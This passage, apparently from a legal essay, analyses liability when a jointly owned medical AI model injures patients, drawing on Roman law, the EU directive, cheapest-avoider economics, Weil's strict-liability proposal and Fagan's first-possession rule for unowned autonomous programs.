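| Roman rule, owners unaware of the fault | $500 million or the whole model | $500 million or the whole model | $500 million or the whole model | Nothing as a borrower |
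| French custody, if it covers models | Possibly all, for the structure | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly all, for the behaviour |
| New EU directive | Up to $500 million | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Up to $500 million |

Roman law treated co-owners of a slave who caused harm much as joint liability would. The victim could sue any one of them for the full amount, and that owner could avoid paying only by handing over the whole slave, not just his share. If the other owners refused to cooperate, he had to pay and then sue them for their part. Under this rule, S could not settle the patients' claims by giving them 5% of the model. The Digest did let a co-owner escape liability by giving up his share before the lawsuit formally began, so an author could have done the same when she learned what had happened at the hospital.

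The Digest was fairer between the owners themselves. An owner who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it could not make an innocent co-owner share the cost. On that principle, S could recover everything from D if D had ignored its own test results, though that right would be worth very little if D were bankrupt.

The authors could protect themselves by holding their share through a company or a collecting society. They would then ordinarily lose at most their stake, $50,000 each. Roman law set roughly the same limit for an owner who handed over the slave. But if D can't pay, the patients would bear the loss, and people could reasonably ask why the authors should together take 5% of the profits while those the model hurt go without compensation. Compulsory insurance, paid for out of the model's income before anyone takes a share, would deal with this better.

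The authors could instead ask for income without title. A 5% royalty would bring them about as much money as a share. Nobody would ordinarily treat a person who receives royalties as an owner or manufacturer, though a court that adopted Heine and Quintavalla's Roman claim against people who profit might. Without title, the authors would also have no say over how D used the model.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

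None of this is a reason for liability to follow title or control. The usual economic reason for holding one party liable rather than another comes from Guido Calabresi. His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person will then take the precautions that are worth taking.

Suppose the hospital's tool has a 2% chance of causing the $500 million disaster, an expected cost of $10 million. The hospital could have doctors recheck the tool's negative results for $1 million, which would cut the chance to 0.5% and save $7.5 million. D could run more medical tests for $4 million, which would halve the chance and save $5 million. S could not reduce the chance at any price. The hospital should bear the cost, and making S pay would only take money from them.

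The answer changes if 50 hospitals use the same model. Once each hospital rechecks its results, the remaining risk is $2.5 million per hospital. D's tests would halve that, saving $1.25 million per hospital, or $62.5 million in total, and would still cost $4 million. A defect in the model affects every hospital that uses it, but no single hospital would save enough to justify looking for it. The cheapest arrangement is therefore probably for both D and the hospital to face some liability, which is fairly close to what the EU directive does.

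Finding the cheapest avoider after each accident takes a lot of evidence, though, and the developer has most of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for a simpler rule, under which courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable, meaning it would owe compensation even if it had taken reasonable care.

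Weil objects to negligence because the victim must point to a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. This requirement works for a missing guard rail, but it works badly when nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe and the most important decisions are how much to spend on safety research and whether to release the system at all. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions.

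Suppose D could spend $8 million on research that might lower the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 3%, which would reduce the expected harm to the public by $10 million. Under negligence, D saves money by skipping the research if patients can't prove that a reasonable developer would have done it. Under strict liability, D expects to pay $25 million without the research and $23 million with it, including the $8 million for the research itself. D therefore does the research, and no court has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have done it.

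This does not work for disasters so large that no developer could pay for them. Weil proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 billion. If it also has a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same fault, a $10 billion punitive award after that accident would make the developer bear the full $1 billion expected cost in advance. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would examine the system before release.

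A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would turn a $1 billion award into $10 billion. An award that large might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and $10 billion would be twenty times the patients' $500 million. Weil's best argument is that the Court has also allowed judges to consider harm that might have happened, but a judge would have to be bold to extend that to $10 trillion in potential harm.

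Another objection is that a developer captures only part of the good its model does. If the tool saves 3,000 lives but injures 1,000 patients, the developer earns only subscription fees but must pay $500 million for the injuries, so it may decide to stay out of medicine. This objection is strong for useful tools with ordinary risks, but weak for a system whose worst accident would kill people who never used it or agreed to the risk. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass, drew a similar line. It would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not users.

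### Models that nobody claims

All these rules require an identifiable defendant. Fagan would normally assign ownership of an autonomous system to its maker, but also considers what should happen when nobody can trace the maker. An owner might lose track of a program that carries no identifying information. A program might create another one without instructions, and the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own the new program. Or a maker might hide their connection to a program to avoid tax or liability for accidents.

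Fagan's solution comes from the law of wild animals, under which an unowned elk belongs to whoever captures it. The first person to gain decrypted access to the program would own it, and would take on its tax bills and liabilities. But if the program sits on a server that only one firm uses, that firm owns it, much as a landowner owns the bees that nest on his land, and can always switch off the machine. Fagan doesn't extend this to big cloud companies, because Amazon has no more control over an encrypted program on its servers than anyone else, and no more reason to improve it.

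When capturing a program would cost more than the program is worth, Fagan would have governments or charities subsidise the capture and offer bounties for malicious programs to whoever first captures or eliminates them. He thinks declaring the government the owner by default would achieve nothing, because the government would have no control until somebody caught the program, and people would no longer compete to catch it.

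The rule's weakness is that people can decline ownership to avoid liability. Suppose an abandoned medical chatbot would earn a new owner $5 million, but its users are likely to bring $20 million of claims. No sensible person would take it without a bounty of more than $15 million. Without bounties, people would claim the harmless, profitable programs and leave the dangerous ones running.

Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the current owner of a contaminated site can be made to pay for cleaning it up, even if somebody else caused the pollution. Buyers avoided old industrial sites for that reason, and in 2002 Congress protected purchasers who investigated a site before buying it and took reasonable care afterwards. A first-possession rule for AI would need similar protection, so that a person who captured a program was liable only for what it did afterwards. Roman law instead passed liability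 to each new owner, a rule that would deter the people Fagan wants to attract.

That protection would encourage fraud. A developer facing $500 million of claims could pretend to lose its model and have a friend find it. The Digest treated a person who had dishonestly given up possession as if he still had it, and that rule would be worth copying.

Bounties are also hard to apply to model weights, because capturing one copy doesn't stop the others. Two people could each have a decrypted copy and a fair claim to be first. A dishonest bounty hunter could release ten copies of a model and collect for catching each one. Fagan's rule works better for a running program with a bank account and customers, which somebody can take over or shut down, than for a file that anyone can duplicate.

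Even capturing the program would not compensate the people it had already hurt. France had the same problem in cases like Franck's, where the driver was unknown, and in 1951 it created a public guarantee fund for victims of road accidents. A similar fund for AI, paid for by a levy on developers, could compensate patients when nobody could find an owner. But careful developers would then also pay for harm caused by those who hid.
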